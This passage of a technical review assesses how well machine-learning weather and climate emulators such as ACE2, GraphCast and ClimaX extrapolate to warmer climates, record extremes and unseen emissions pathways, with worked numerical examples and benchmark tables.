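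But all the models made this wind trend too weak. Averaged over its four main centres, the trend is 3.70 metres per second over 34 years in ERA5, but it ranges from −0.91 to 2.22 in the AIMIP runs and from −0.96 to 1.81 in the physics-based runs. The surrogates fall short even though their training data contain the full trend. One reason may be that the trend is tiny on the timescale of training. Spread over the 49,674 six-hour steps in 34 years, it is less than 0.0001 metres per second per step, and land warming is 0.00002 kelvin per step. A network can therefore miss either trend completely with almost no effect on its training loss.

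A mismatch between a surrogate and ERA5 can come from errors in ERA5. In ERA5, the tropical air about 1.5 km above the ocean became drier until the late 1990s, and neither the surrogates nor the physics-based models reproduce this. Other reanalyses disagree with ERA5 about the drying, which may be an artefact of changes in the observations used to produce ERA5.

### Regional extremes and the memory of the soil

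Averages over all land hide regional differences. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* tested ACE2 and NeuralGCM on regional trends from 1981 to 2014, again with 37 runs each. Both reproduced the Arctic's faster warming, although the prescribed sea ice and SST probably accounted for much of it. Both also came closer than physics-based models to the observed warming of the tropical upper troposphere, which those models exaggerate by almost a factor of two. In the northern mid-latitudes, ACE2 reproduced the vertical profile of warming best, ahead of NeuralGCM, which has a dynamical core. ACE2's success in the tropics looks less impressive after the fixed-carbon-dioxide runs, which showed that it depended on the wrong input.

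The results were worse for heat extremes and drying. The benchmark measured heat extremes by the temperature of each year's hottest day. Both models captured its rise in Western Europe but underestimated it in the southwestern United States, where the trend is the largest in North America. NeuralGCM also captured the trend in the Midwest, but ACE2 did not. Neither model reproduced the drying of arid regions, although both generally came closer than the physics-based models.

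Neither model has a soil component, which may be part of the problem. Wet soil cools the air by evaporation for weeks after rain, and dry soil lets the air heat up. Gan Zhang tested whether the ACE2 surrogates reproduce this effect. He compared each one with its own parent to separate inherited errors from new ones.

The surrogates inherited most of their errors in temperature extremes from their training data. In 2001–2010, SHiELD had 1.2 to 3.2 times as many hot land days as ERA5, depending on the threshold for a hot day, which ranged from 25°C to 35°C. ACE2-SHiELD had a similar excess, while ACE2-ERA5 roughly matched ERA5. ACE2S-SHiELD+ reproduced its parent model's hot-day counts to within 1.4 percent in years withheld from training. These surrogates can therefore supply realistic hot-day counts once users correct for the parent model's bias.

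The surrogates did lose much of the land's memory. Zhang measured this by correlating each day's temperature anomaly over land with the anomaly some days later. In summer, the correlation fell below 0.1 after 12 days in SHiELD and 11 in ERA5, but within 8 days in the surrogates. A second measure was the correlation between evaporation and rainfall two to four weeks earlier. It is small even in ERA5, at 0.043, but in the surrogates it was only 17 to 23 percent of their parents' value. In both parents, soil moisture accounts for more than 90 percent of this correlation in summer.

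NeuralGCM kept most of the summer temperature memory but lost about four-fifths of the rainfall memory. A model can therefore produce a realistic temperature record while missing a process. A surrogate without soil moisture cannot properly represent how a dry spring dries the soil and makes the following summer hotter. Zhang suggests that land that cannot dry out may also respond wrongly to a warmer ocean.

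### Forecasts that start in a warmer climate

Forecasting weather is a narrower test than reproducing a trend. The network starts from the present state of the atmosphere, which already includes whatever warming has taken place, and only has to predict the next few days.

*Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first such tests across different climates. It covers three weather models, ECMWF's AIFS, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, all trained mainly on data from 1979 to 2018. Each model made a ten-day forecast from every day of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049 that was 2.9 kelvin warmer than pre-industrial times and 1.5 kelvin warmer than 2023. A physics-based model with grid boxes about 9 km wide supplied both the starting conditions for 2049 and the outcomes used to check those forecasts.

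The forecasts for 2049 were about as accurate as those for 2023. A network that had only memorised the weather of its training years could not have achieved this, so the result is evidence of generalisation. Rackow and colleagues infer that the processes that move weather systems from day to day change little in a warmer climate.

Temperatures also drifted in the same forecasts. In the 2049 climate, the global average fell by 0.04 kelvin per day in AIFS and by 0.07 in Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather also cooled by 0.03 kelvin per day in 1955 and 2023, so the warmer climate does not explain all of its cooling. GraphCast's global average stayed steady, but only because warming over the tropical oceans offset cooling over land. The cooling over land was strongest in many of the regions that had warmed most between 2023 and 2049. In the colder climate of 1955, AIFS and GraphCast warmed by 0.3 kelvin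 in ten days.

A simple calculation shows how a forecast can be good and still have a drift that would ruin a projection. Suppose that the atmosphere starts 2 kelvin warmer than the training climate, and that the network removes 2 percent of this difference every day:

A(t) = 2 · 0.98ᵗ

It cools by 0.04 kelvin on the first day and by 0.37 kelvin in ten days. If the typical local error of a ten-day forecast is otherwise 3 kelvin, this drift raises it to only 3.02. After 100 days, though, only 0.27 kelvin of the original 2 would remain. A prescribed ocean would prevent some of this cooling in a long rollout, but the ten-day score can't be used to determine how much.

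The pull already shows in forecasts of today's weather. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) examined winter land temperatures in forecasts by Pangu-Weather and NVIDIA's FourCastNet from December 2020 to February 2025. On average, both models' training data came from about 25 years earlier.

| | FourCastNet | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, two days ahead | −0.35 K | −0.26 K |
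| Average error, nine days ahead | −0.45 K | −0.07 K |
| Hottest tenth of temperatures, nine days ahead | −0.91 K | −0.34 K |
| Coldest tenth of temperatures, nine days ahead | Close to zero | +0.12 K |

The forecasts most closely resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier. Their errors were largest for the hottest temperatures, which have the fewest examples in the training data. Temperatures cold enough to fall in the coldest tenth of recent ones appear in that data two to three times as often as temperatures hot enough to fall in the hottest tenth.

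Pangu-Weather's average error shrank between lead times of two and nine days, which does not fit a steady pull towards the training climate. The forecasts also started from a US weather analysis, while Landsberg and Barnes checked them against ERA5. A difference between the two datasets could explain part of the error at short range.

ACE2 gives clearer evidence because it ran for decades from a single starting state. For 1996–2010, which its training data left out, its winter land temperatures were 0.35 kelvin too low and again resembled a climate 15 to 20 years earlier. In the eastern United States the lag was about 30 years. ACE2 had trained on years before and after this period, including warmer years after 2010, so the error did not come from having to go beyond the warmest training climate. It suggests a pull towards the average of the training data, which is centred on about 1975.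 The error was largest in the regions, seasons and parts of the temperature range that had warmed most, so it affected cold winter days more than hot ones.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of local conditions absent from the training data. For every land grid cell outside the Antarctic and every calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. Any value beyond these limits in the test year counted as a record. Counting each combination of place and time once, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

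One study compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, another AI weather model, with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model. Across all days, the AI models were generally more accurate than HRES, except Pangu-Weather for temperature. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The AI models also predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. These errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if the forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit near its hottest training value. A test on 2018 gave the same result.

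Both findings can be true because records are rare. The 2020 heat records make up about one in 1,100 test cases. If a model's typical error were 2 kelvin on ordinary days and 4 kelvin on records, its overall error would be 2.003 kelvin.

It is harder to tell whether the networks failed to extrapolate. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each give a single forecast. Developers often train such models to minimise squared error, which rewards a forecast of the average outcome over all the ways the weather might develop. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather. Suppose that temperature departures from normal have a standard deviation of 4 kelvin, and that a forecast x has the same spread as the outcome y and correlates with it at r = 0.9. If both follow a normal distribution, the forecast with the smallest squared error is 0.9x, which also has the smallest absolute error, another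 common training target:

| | Original forecast, x | Shrunk forecast, 0.9x |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error over all days | 1.79 K | 1.74 K |
| Average shortfall on days 12 K above normal | 1.2 K | 2.3 K |
| Average shortfall on days 16 K above normal | 1.6 K | 3.0 K |

The two forecasts contain the same information, since dividing the second by 0.9 gives x. The shrunk forecast is better overall, but it is nearly twice as far off on extremes, and its shortfall grows with the size of the extreme. Zhang and colleagues found this same pattern, but because shrinking alone can produce it, it does not by itself demonstrate a failure outside the training range.

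Scoring only the days on which a record occurred also favours models that predict extremes too often, because it never counts false alarms. This problem is known as the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues address it with several further tests. In one, they shifted each model's forecasts up or down and recorded what share of the predicted records came true and what share of the actual records the model had predicted. HRES was better at every lead time. Shrinkage should matter much less here, because shifting the forecasts largely compensates for it.

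Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, reached a different conclusion about the same AI models in the same year. They first converted every forecast into probabilities by fitting it to the outcomes at each grid point. The only constraint was that a higher forecast must never give lower chances of a high outcome. They then scored only the part of each prediction above a threshold t:

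∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the predicted probability that the value will be at most z, and the second term is 1 if the outcome y was at most z and 0 otherwise. The score also includes days without an extreme, so false alarms worsen it. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts in most cases, even at thresholds that corresponded to new records.

These results can both be correct. The fitting step can undo a soft upper limit, as long as the network still forecasts higher temperatures for hotter days. The fitting uses outcomes from the same year as the forecasts, which a forecaster would not have had. Biegert and colleagues therefore measured how much useful information a forecast contains, and a model can forecast the hottest temperatures several degrees too low without scoring any worse. They also averaged the data onto a much coarser grid, which smooths out local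 extremes.

A forecaster can avoid the problem of averages by using an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast), with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They examined forecasts up to five days ahead for heat over land in 2022, and defined records much as Zhang and colleagues did.

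| | Records above every member of the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 39–45% | (baseline) |
| ECMWF ensemble, statistically corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than any member of the ECMWF ensemble had forecast, even 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, still gave it a substantial probability.

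The statistically corrected ensemble missed as few records as the AI models. The correction removes local biases and widens the forecast range where it is too narrow, so these known faults explain most of the records the uncorrected ensemble missed. The AI models' Brier scores still improved more because their probabilities were better.

The ranking also depends on which dataset is treated as the truth. Only about half of the 2022 temperature records in ERA5 were also records in ECMWF's operational analysis. The AI models clearly outperformed ECMWF's forecasts when measured against the analysis, on which they had received their final training, but the results were mixed against ERA5. At 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles missed 50 to 52 percent of records and ECMWF's ensemble missed 62 to 63 percent, so the AI models kept an advantage, but a smaller one than against the analysis.

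Physics-based forecasts are no longer generally better at predicting record heat a few days ahead. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation. The Science Advances team has also begun testing probabilistic models, according to Physics World.

### Tropical cyclones stronger than any in training

Weather that breaks a local record may still resemble weather from elsewhere in a network's training data. A temperature of 40°C was unprecedented in London in 2022 but is common in southern Spain, and a network trained on data from both places may be able to apply what it learned from one to the other. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred in other regions.

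Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this idea by controlling a network's training data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. Sun and colleagues trained five versions of FourCastNet, one of them on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. Another used the same data without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the three strongest classes. Two more left out these storms in just one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific.

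They then tested the networks on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Category 5 begins at sustained winds of 252 km/h and Category 2 ends at 177 km/h, so the version trained without strong storms had to predict official wind speeds more than 40 percent above any in its training data.

That version could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. The versions that lacked strong storms in only one basin did better and could apply some of what they had learned from other oceans. All versions were about equally accurate for global weather, so an ordinary forecast score would not have shown the difference. Because the comparison changes only the training data, it is stronger evidence of failed extrapolation than a comparison between an AI model and a physics-based one. However, it covers only one network design, and newer models might do better.

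*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of newer models. It evaluates three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational ones improved on ECMWF's ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the whole globe. This does not contradict Sun and colleagues, because strong storms had not been removed from these models' training data.

Transfer between basins can therefore help when a storm is unprecedented in one ocean but similar storms have occurred in another. In a warmer climate, the strongest storms may exceed any on record in any ocean, and a network trained on past data would then have no comparable examples to learn from.

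## Emulators that map emissions directly to climate

Scenario emulators learn from simulations of the future, which include warmer climates that are missing from the historical record. They predict yearly climate averages directly from emissions, so errors can't build up over a rollout. Developers can test them by withholding an entire simulated future from training.

Most of these simulations follow the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), a standard set of storylines about population, energy use and climate policy. In a name such as SSP2-4.5, the first number identifies the storyline and the second is the approximate extra energy trapped in 2100, in W/m². The four most common range from SSP1-2.6, with deep emission cuts, through SSP2-4.5 and SSP3-7.0, to SSP5-8.5, with very high emissions.

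*ClimateBench v1.0* (Watson-Parris, Rao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first standard test for scenario emulators. The emulators take as inputs cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, methane emissions, and maps of sulfur dioxide and soot, the dataset's main sources of human-made aerosols. They predict yearly maps of mean temperature, the gap between daily maximum and minimum temperature, mean precipitation and heavy precipitation. They train on about 750 years of simulations from the parent model, NorESM2, which cover the historical period, two variants of it with only greenhouse gases or only aerosols changing, and three SSPs. They are tested on SSP2-4.5 in 2080–2100.

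### Withheld years and withheld pathways

If a developer withholds a random tenth of the years in a simulation, each neighbouring year has a 90 percent chance of being in the training data. About 99 percent of the withheld years therefore have at least one neighbour there. The climate response changes little from one year to the next, so an emulator can score well by interpolating between nearby years. Withholding a whole emissions pathway removes these neighbours.

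A pathway withheld from training can still lie between two training pathways. Watson-Parris and colleagues withheld SSP2-4.5 so that emulators would interpolate between milder and more severe pathways. They scored only the last two decades because the pathways hardly differ at first. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) similarly trains on SSP1-2.6 and SSP5-8.5 and tests on the two pathways in between. It describes its emulator as an interpolation algorithm that is not expected to have skill beyond the training range.

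The emulator in *GEN2* (2025) was trained on SSP5-8.5 and tested on the three milder scenarios. The paper presents this as extrapolation to unseen scenarios, but SSP5-8.5 passes through the same levels of global warming before reaching higher ones. The test can show whether the emulator is accurate under slower warming, but not whether it is accurate in a climate hotter than those in its training data.

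A pathway can also be new because it combines forcings in a way the training data did not, even if each forcing stays within its training range. In *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation*, Womack, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) withheld mostly scenarios of this kind from training. A few others, including SSP5-8.5, also had forcings whose size fell outside the training range.

### A fixed coefficient for each grid cell

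Any network that interpolates between pathways has a simple competitor. Linear pattern scaling assumes that the change at each place is a fixed multiple of global mean warming:

ΔT_local = w · ΔT_global

For an illustrative grid cell in northern Canada, suppose that the parent model's training runs give these values:

| Training pathway, late century | Global warming | Local warming |
|---|---|---|
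| SSP1-2.6 | 1.5 K | 2.5 K |
| SSP3-7.0 | 3.0 K | 4.7 K |
| SSP5-8.5 | 4.0 K | 6.4 K |

The least-squares coefficient is the sum of the products of global and local warming, divided by the sum of the squares of global warming:

w = (1.5 · 2.5 + 3.0 · 4.7 + 4.0 · 6.4) / (1.5² + 3.0² + 4.0²) = 1.59

To start from emissions, the emulator needs a second coefficient that converts cumulative carbon dioxide emissions to global warming, since the two are roughly proportional. At 0.45 kelvin per trillion tonnes, a withheld pathway that emits 5 trillion tonnes warms the globe by 2.25 kelvin and the cell by 3.6 kelvin. The emulator calculates precipitation the same way, with a different w.

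### Deep networks against a straight line

Watson-Parris and colleagues included pattern scaling in their 2022 comparison of emulators, and it predicted maps of temperature and precipitation with lower errors than their neural network. But they gave it the parent model's true global temperature, which the other emulators had to work out from emissions. Later papers left pattern scaling out of the ranking and named deep networks as the best performers.

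Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, repeated the comparison with cumulative carbon dioxide as the only input to pattern scaling. ClimaX is a transformer with 108 million parameters, pre-trained on a large archive of climate simulations. The CNN-LSTM is the neural network from the 2022 paper, which takes in ten years of emissions at a time. Pattern scaling has about 28,000 parameters, two for each grid cell. The table gives normalised errors in the maps for 2080–2100:

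| Variable | Pattern scaling | ClimaX | CNN-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean temperature | 0.079 | 0.085 | 0.107 |
| Daily temperature range | 8.02 | 6.69 | 9.92 |
| Mean precipitation | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.13 |
| Heavy precipitation | 2.25 | 2.68 | 2.61 |

Pattern scaling performed best on three of the four variables. ClimaX did better on global averages of precipitation and on daily temperature range, which depends strongly on aerosols.

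The result for precipitation is surprising, since rainfall does not respond linearly to warming. Lütjens and colleagues traced part of it to natural variability. Each ClimateBench target is the average of only three runs with different starting states. If natural fluctuations in a grid cell's rainfall have a standard deviation of 0.3 mm per day, averaging three runs reduces it to 0.17, and averaging fifty reduces it to 0.04. A flexible network can fit a wet decade that arose by chance as if emissions had caused it, while a linear fit is not flexible enough to do so.

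They tested this explanation with another parent model, MPI-ESM1.2-LR, which has 50 runs per pathway. They trained both emulators on averages of between 1 and 50 runs and scored them against the average of all 50. For precipitation, pattern scaling was better with three runs, the two were equal at about six, and the CNN-LSTM was better with more. For temperature, pattern scaling was better at every number of runs.

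The crossover follows from splitting the expected squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains no matter how many runs are available, and variance comes from fitting noise. In a made-up example, the squared bias is 6.0 for the straight line and 5.4 for the network, and the variances are 1/n and 4.6/n for n runs. With three runs, the total squared error is 6.3 for the straight line and 6.9 for the network. The two errors are equal with six runs, and with fifty runs they are 6.0 for the straight line and 5.5 for the network.

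The network's real advantage at fifty runs was also small, with a typical precipitation error of 0.075 mm per day against 0.079. Lütjens and colleagues had also stopped its training when the test error stopped improving, so it had some help from the test data. They tested only one network design on the larger dataset, and a better design might gain more. SSP2-4.5 lies inside the training range, so the emulators' ranking on it is little evidence of how well they extrapolate.

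### Moving the test to the outer pathways

Navarro, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do Machine Learning Climate Models Work in Changing Climate Dynamics?*, withheld each of three other SSPs in turn. They trained on 1850–2014 plus the remaining pathways, separately for each of five parent models. Besides ClimaX, they tested two networks built on local image filters, U-Net and ConvLSTM, the second of which also has a memory. The table shows how the temperature error changed from the usual SSP2-4.5 test, as a range over the five parent models:

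| Withheld pathway | U-Net | ConvLSTM | ClimaX |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-2.6 | +45 to +67% | −4 to +2% | +30 to +135% |
| SSP3-7.0 | −25 to −11% | −1 to +1% | −1 to +15% |
| SSP5-8.5 | +28 to +69% | −4 to +2% | −1 to +37% |

U-Net and ClimaX did much worse on the outer pathways than on SSP3-7.0, which has training pathways on both sides. Heat alone can't explain the difference, because SSP1-2.6, one of the outer pathways, is the coolest of the four. The other pathways pass through its level of warming, but with different emissions. ConvLSTM's steady error shows that it was insensitive to the change of pathway, but not that it was accurate.

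The same study trained networks on 1850–2014 alone and tested them on 2015–2023. Errors mostly fell, by up to 25 percent for U-Net. But the baseline was still SSP2-4.5, which runs to 2100, so the study compared errors over the nine years just after the training period with errors over a period that extends far beyond it.

### Contaminated test data

*Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (Navarro, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, used a stricter design. Here "no-analog" means that the forcing drives the climate outside the range of the historical training data. The paper addresses contamination, in which test data or something close to them have already entered training. Many emulators learn from archives that include simulations of the future. If the test pathway was among them, a good score may reflect memorization, even if the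 developers withheld that pathway in the final stage of training.

Navarro and colleagues therefore restricted this stage to 1850–2014, for two parent models. Their new baseline was a random tenth of the historical samples. The table shows changes in error from that baseline, with temperature first and precipitation second:

| Test | U-Net | ConvLSTM | ClimaX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2023 | −3 to −1%; +2% | −4 to −2%; 0 to +2% | +3 to +5%; +3 to +5% |
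| SSP1-2.6, 2015–2100 | −4 to −2%; +3 to +4% | −4 to −3%; +2 to +4% | +4 to +5%; +4 to +5% |
| SSP5-8.5, 2015–2100 | −4 to −3%; +5 to +7% | −5 to −3%; +4 to +7% | +6 to +8%; +7 to +8% |

ClimaX had the lowest errors overall but lost the most accuracy when conditions changed. Navarro and colleagues think its result may be optimistic because its pre-training included historical runs from the same archive. This is a weaker form of contamination than training on the test pathway, because historical runs show how a parent model behaves but do not include its projections for 2100.

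The small percentages are easy to misread. All three networks had errors of 0.8 to 1.1 in the benchmark's units even on historical data, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the best emulators. For one parent model, ClimaX's precipitation error rose from 0.793 to 0.860 under SSP5-8.5. If the added error is independent of the old one, its size is

√(0.860² − 0.793²) = 0.33

That is as large as the whole error of a good emulator, although the total rose by only 8 percent. The high baseline also makes the improvement in temperature hard to interpret. Navarro and colleagues suggest that a steady warming trend is easier to reproduce than the natural swings of the historical period, but in a poorly fitted network, other errors could mask a wrong response to warming.

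### Past the highest carbon dioxide in training

Clyne, Kaltenborn and colleagues (2026), in *Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning*, trained ArchesClimate-SSP on the historical period and five SSPs from the French climate model IPSL-CM6A-LR. The emulator steps through monthly states of the atmosphere and upper ocean, so it is not a pure scenario emulator, but it takes greenhouse gases, aerosols and ozone as inputs. The training data excluded SSP5-8.5, in which carbon dioxide passes the training maximum in 2081. Under that scenario, the emulator's global temperature stayed close to that of IPSL-CM6A-LR until 2100, with the largest errors in the Arctic.

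This is a success at moderate extrapolation, although SSP5-8.5 had helped guide design choices. It does not show that the emulator attributes the warming correctly. Clyne and colleagues tested this in another pathway by holding one gas at a time at its pre-industrial level. Removing the rise in nitrous oxide, which has a much smaller effect than carbon dioxide, lowered the emulator's global temperature for 2100 by 2.0 kelvin, compared with a standard estimate of 0.2. The two gases rise together in the SSPs, so the network failed to separate their effects, much as other surrogates failed to separate those of ocean temperature and carbon dioxide.

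### Extreme rain in a much warmer climate

Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari (2026), in *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections*, asked whether a correction learned from the past still holds in a warm future. Coarse climate models produce too little extreme rain, and an emulator trained on one reproduces this error. Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on observations, might remove the error, but there are no observations of 2100 to check the result against. Bouabid and colleagues therefore used a high-resolution model, CESM-HR, in place of the real world, because its simulated future is known.

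Their emulator receives the global mean temperature and the day of the year. It spreads the temperature over the map by linear pattern scaling, then generates a random but realistic day of rain, temperature, humidity and wind. The experiment had three stages:

1. They pre-trained the emulator on a coarse model, MPI-ESM1.2-LR, including its SSP1-2.6 and SSP5-8.5 runs.
2. They fine-tuned it on one CESM-HR run for 1950–2015, with 2,500 training steps compared with about 100,000 before.
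3. They compared its output for 2080–2100 with ten CESM-HR runs under very high emissions, more than 4 kelvin above pre-industrial temperatures.

The fine-tuned emulator matched the distribution of daily rain over land in the warm climate, including most of its extremes. In the tropics, the rain on each year's wettest day increased by 7.7 percent per kelvin in the emulator, compared with 6.6 percent in CESM-HR and 3 percent in the coarse model.

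Pre-training had already included a very warm climate, so the experiment does not show that the emulator could have extrapolated from historical data alone. The correction carried over only in part, because the map of where extreme rain intensifies still came largely from the coarse model. Individual grid cells also had random errors of up to 10 percent, and some events were implausibly large.

Bouabid and colleagues then fine-tuned the emulator on ERA5 instead. It projects that, at 3 kelvin of warming, rain events that once occurred every 50 years over land will become about four times as frequent. This increase is at or above the upper end of current climate model projections. They caution against relying on the result yet, because only one high-resolution model has been used as a test.

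### Where a fixed pattern breaks down

*Origin and Limits of Invariant Warming Patterns in Climate Models* (2024) explains why pattern scaling works so well for the standard pathways. A simplified version treats each place separately, with heat capacity C, feedback λ and forcing R:

C dT/dt = R − λT

If the forcing grows exponentially, R = r·exp(kt), the temperature eventually grows at the same rate:

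T = r · exp(kt) / (λ + kC)

The ratio of warming between any two places is then constant, as pattern scaling assumes. The full theory also requires a fixed geographical pattern of forcing, linear feedbacks, and heat transport that responds linearly and in the same way at all times.

An abrupt change breaks the rule. Take λ = 1 W/m² per kelvin everywhere, with a heat capacity of 2 on land and 50 in a deep ocean, in W/m² per kelvin multiplied by one year. The table gives the warming per W/m² of current forcing:

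| Forcing | Land | Ocean | Land/ocean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing by 2% a year | 0.96 K | 0.50 K | 1.9 |
| Abrupt, after 5 years | 0.92 K | 0.10 K | 9.6 |
| Abrupt, after 50 years | 1.00 K | 0.63 K | 1.6 |
| Abrupt, after 200 years | 1.00 K | 0.98 K | 1.0 |

Land and ocean exchange heat, which reduces the contrast in their warming, but the ratio still changes with time. Overshoot pathways, in which carbon dioxide peaks and then falls, cause a milder form of the same problem. Land cools soon after the peak while the deep ocean stays warm, so the same level of global warming corresponds to different regional patterns on the way up and on the way down. Arctic feedbacks are too nonlinear for a fixed coefficient, which also cannot represent a tipping point.

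Pattern scaling fails for aerosols because their forcing is concentrated near their sources. Suppose two pathways both reach 2.25 kelvin of global warming, but only one removes the aerosols above the grid cell in the earlier example. Removing them warms the cell by an extra 0.8 kelvin, but pattern scaling gives 3.6 kelvin of local warming in both cases. *FaIRGP* (2023), an emulator that combines pattern scaling with a flexible statistical correction, inherited some of this error when only aerosols changed.

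Deep networks receive maps of aerosol emissions and could in principle do better. Watson-Parris and colleagues tested their emulators on a version of SSP2-4.5 in which only aerosols change. The neural network's normalised error in the temperature map rose from 0.11 to 2.1. Part of this increase comes from dividing the error by the average temperature change, which is much smaller in that run. They still concluded that none of their emulators had fully learned the separate effect of each forcing, although the training data included a historical run with aerosols alone.

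Training on more varied emissions pathways may help. Womack and colleagues used a simple climate model to calculate how each change in the training emissions would affect an emulator's errors, then adjusted the emissions step by step. A small network trained on one of these artificial pathways outperformed the same network trained on six standard ones, and it better separated the effects of greenhouse gases and aerosols. The artificial pathways also helped when the team ran them through a more detailed model, though that model still averages temperature around each circle of latitude. Nobody has yet shown the same gain for regional aerosols in a full climate model.

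The evidence for overshoot is mildly encouraging. Clyne and colleagues trained and designed ArchesClimate-SSP without using SSP5-3.4, a pathway whose carbon dioxide peaks in mid-century. In the pathway's last decade, the emulator had a typical land temperature error of 0.97 kelvin. The error was 1.10 kelvin for MESMER-M, a statistical emulator that scales local temperature from global temperature, even though it was given the parent climate model's true global temperature. This gap is too small to establish which emulator is more accurate on overshoot, since retraining ArchesClimate-SSP with another random seed could change its error on a different pathway by about a fifth.

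ArchesClimate-SSP warmed too quickly when Clyne and colleagues quadrupled carbon dioxide at once. Much like ACE2-SOM, it came within 1 kelvin of its final temperature in the first five years. A version with the same architecture but a plain squared-error loss warmed gradually, by 3.5 kelvin over about 75 years, although it ended too cool. Clyne and colleagues suspect that the main version's loss, which rewards a realistic spread of outcomes for the current forcing, led the network to omit the ocean's delay of warming.

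## What conservation laws, physics solvers and decomposed models add

More varied training data can fix a surrogate only if a parent model can generate them. Developers can also build known physics into the surrogate, so that part of its behaviour no longer depends on the training data. They can impose a conservation law on the output, use a physics solver for part of the calculation, or divide the task into simpler parts.

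Comparing finished models such as NeuralGCM and cBottle can't show how much built-in physics helps, because the models differ in too many other ways. Pairs of models that share their training data and differ in little except the physics give better evidence.

### Closing a global budget

A network's raw output does not conserve mass, water or energy exactly, so some developers correct it after every step. Let x be a predicted field, ⟨x⟩ its global mean, and B the mean that the budget requires. Two simple corrections close the gap:

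additive: x′ = x + (B − ⟨x⟩)

multiplicative: x′ = x · B / ⟨x⟩

Averaging either line over the globe gives ⟨x′⟩ = B.

ACE2 uses both, and Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators*, set out the formulas. Dry air has no sources or sinks, so if its predicted mean pressure rises by 0.02 hPa in one step, the program subtracts 0.02 hPa everywhere. For water, the change in the amount stored in the air, W, must equal evaporation E minus precipitation P:

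⟨ΔW⟩ / Δt = ⟨E⟩ − ⟨P⟩

Suppose the network predicts 2.9 mm of evaporation per day, 3.0 mm of rain, and a rise of 0.1 mm per day in stored water. To balance the water budget, rain must be 2.8 mm, so the program multiplies rain everywhere by 2.8/3.0. This keeps dry places dry, whereas subtracting 0.2 mm everywhere would give deserts negative rain. But it is impossible to tell from the budget alone which term was wrong, because multiplying evaporation by 3.1/2.9 would also balance it and leave rain at 3.0 mm.

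For energy, the usual target is air temperature. ACE2S-SHiELD+ adds the same amount everywhere, while the correction in CAMulator, a surrogate for another US atmosphere model, is multiplicative, as Clark and colleagues note. Neither can repair a wrong pattern of warming. Take a planet with 70 percent ocean and 30 percent land, where the air is at 290 kelvin over the ocean and 282 kelvin over land before any warming. Suppose that every column of air has the same heat capacity, and that the energy budget requires 4.6 kelvin of warming on average:

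| Warming in kelvin | Over ocean | Over land | Global mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Surrogate, uncorrected | 3.5 | −1.0 | 2.15 |
| After additive correction | 5.95 | 1.45 | 4.6 |
| After multiplicative correction | 5.98 | 1.38 | 4.6 |

Both corrections close the budget exactly, but land air still warms about 4.5 kelvin less than ocean air, when it should warm 2 kelvin more. Ocean air, which was half a kelvin too cool before the corrections, is almost 2 kelvin too warm after them. A global budget is a single equation, so it constrains the average of the 64,800 columns in a one-degree grid but not the differences between them. This is consistent with the ACE experiments, in which an energy constraint alone did not correct the response to a warmer ocean.

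A developer can instead add a penalty to the training loss. Let r be the imbalance in the budget, r₀ the imbalance that would fit the training data best, and μ the weight of the penalty:

L = (r − r₀)² + μ r²

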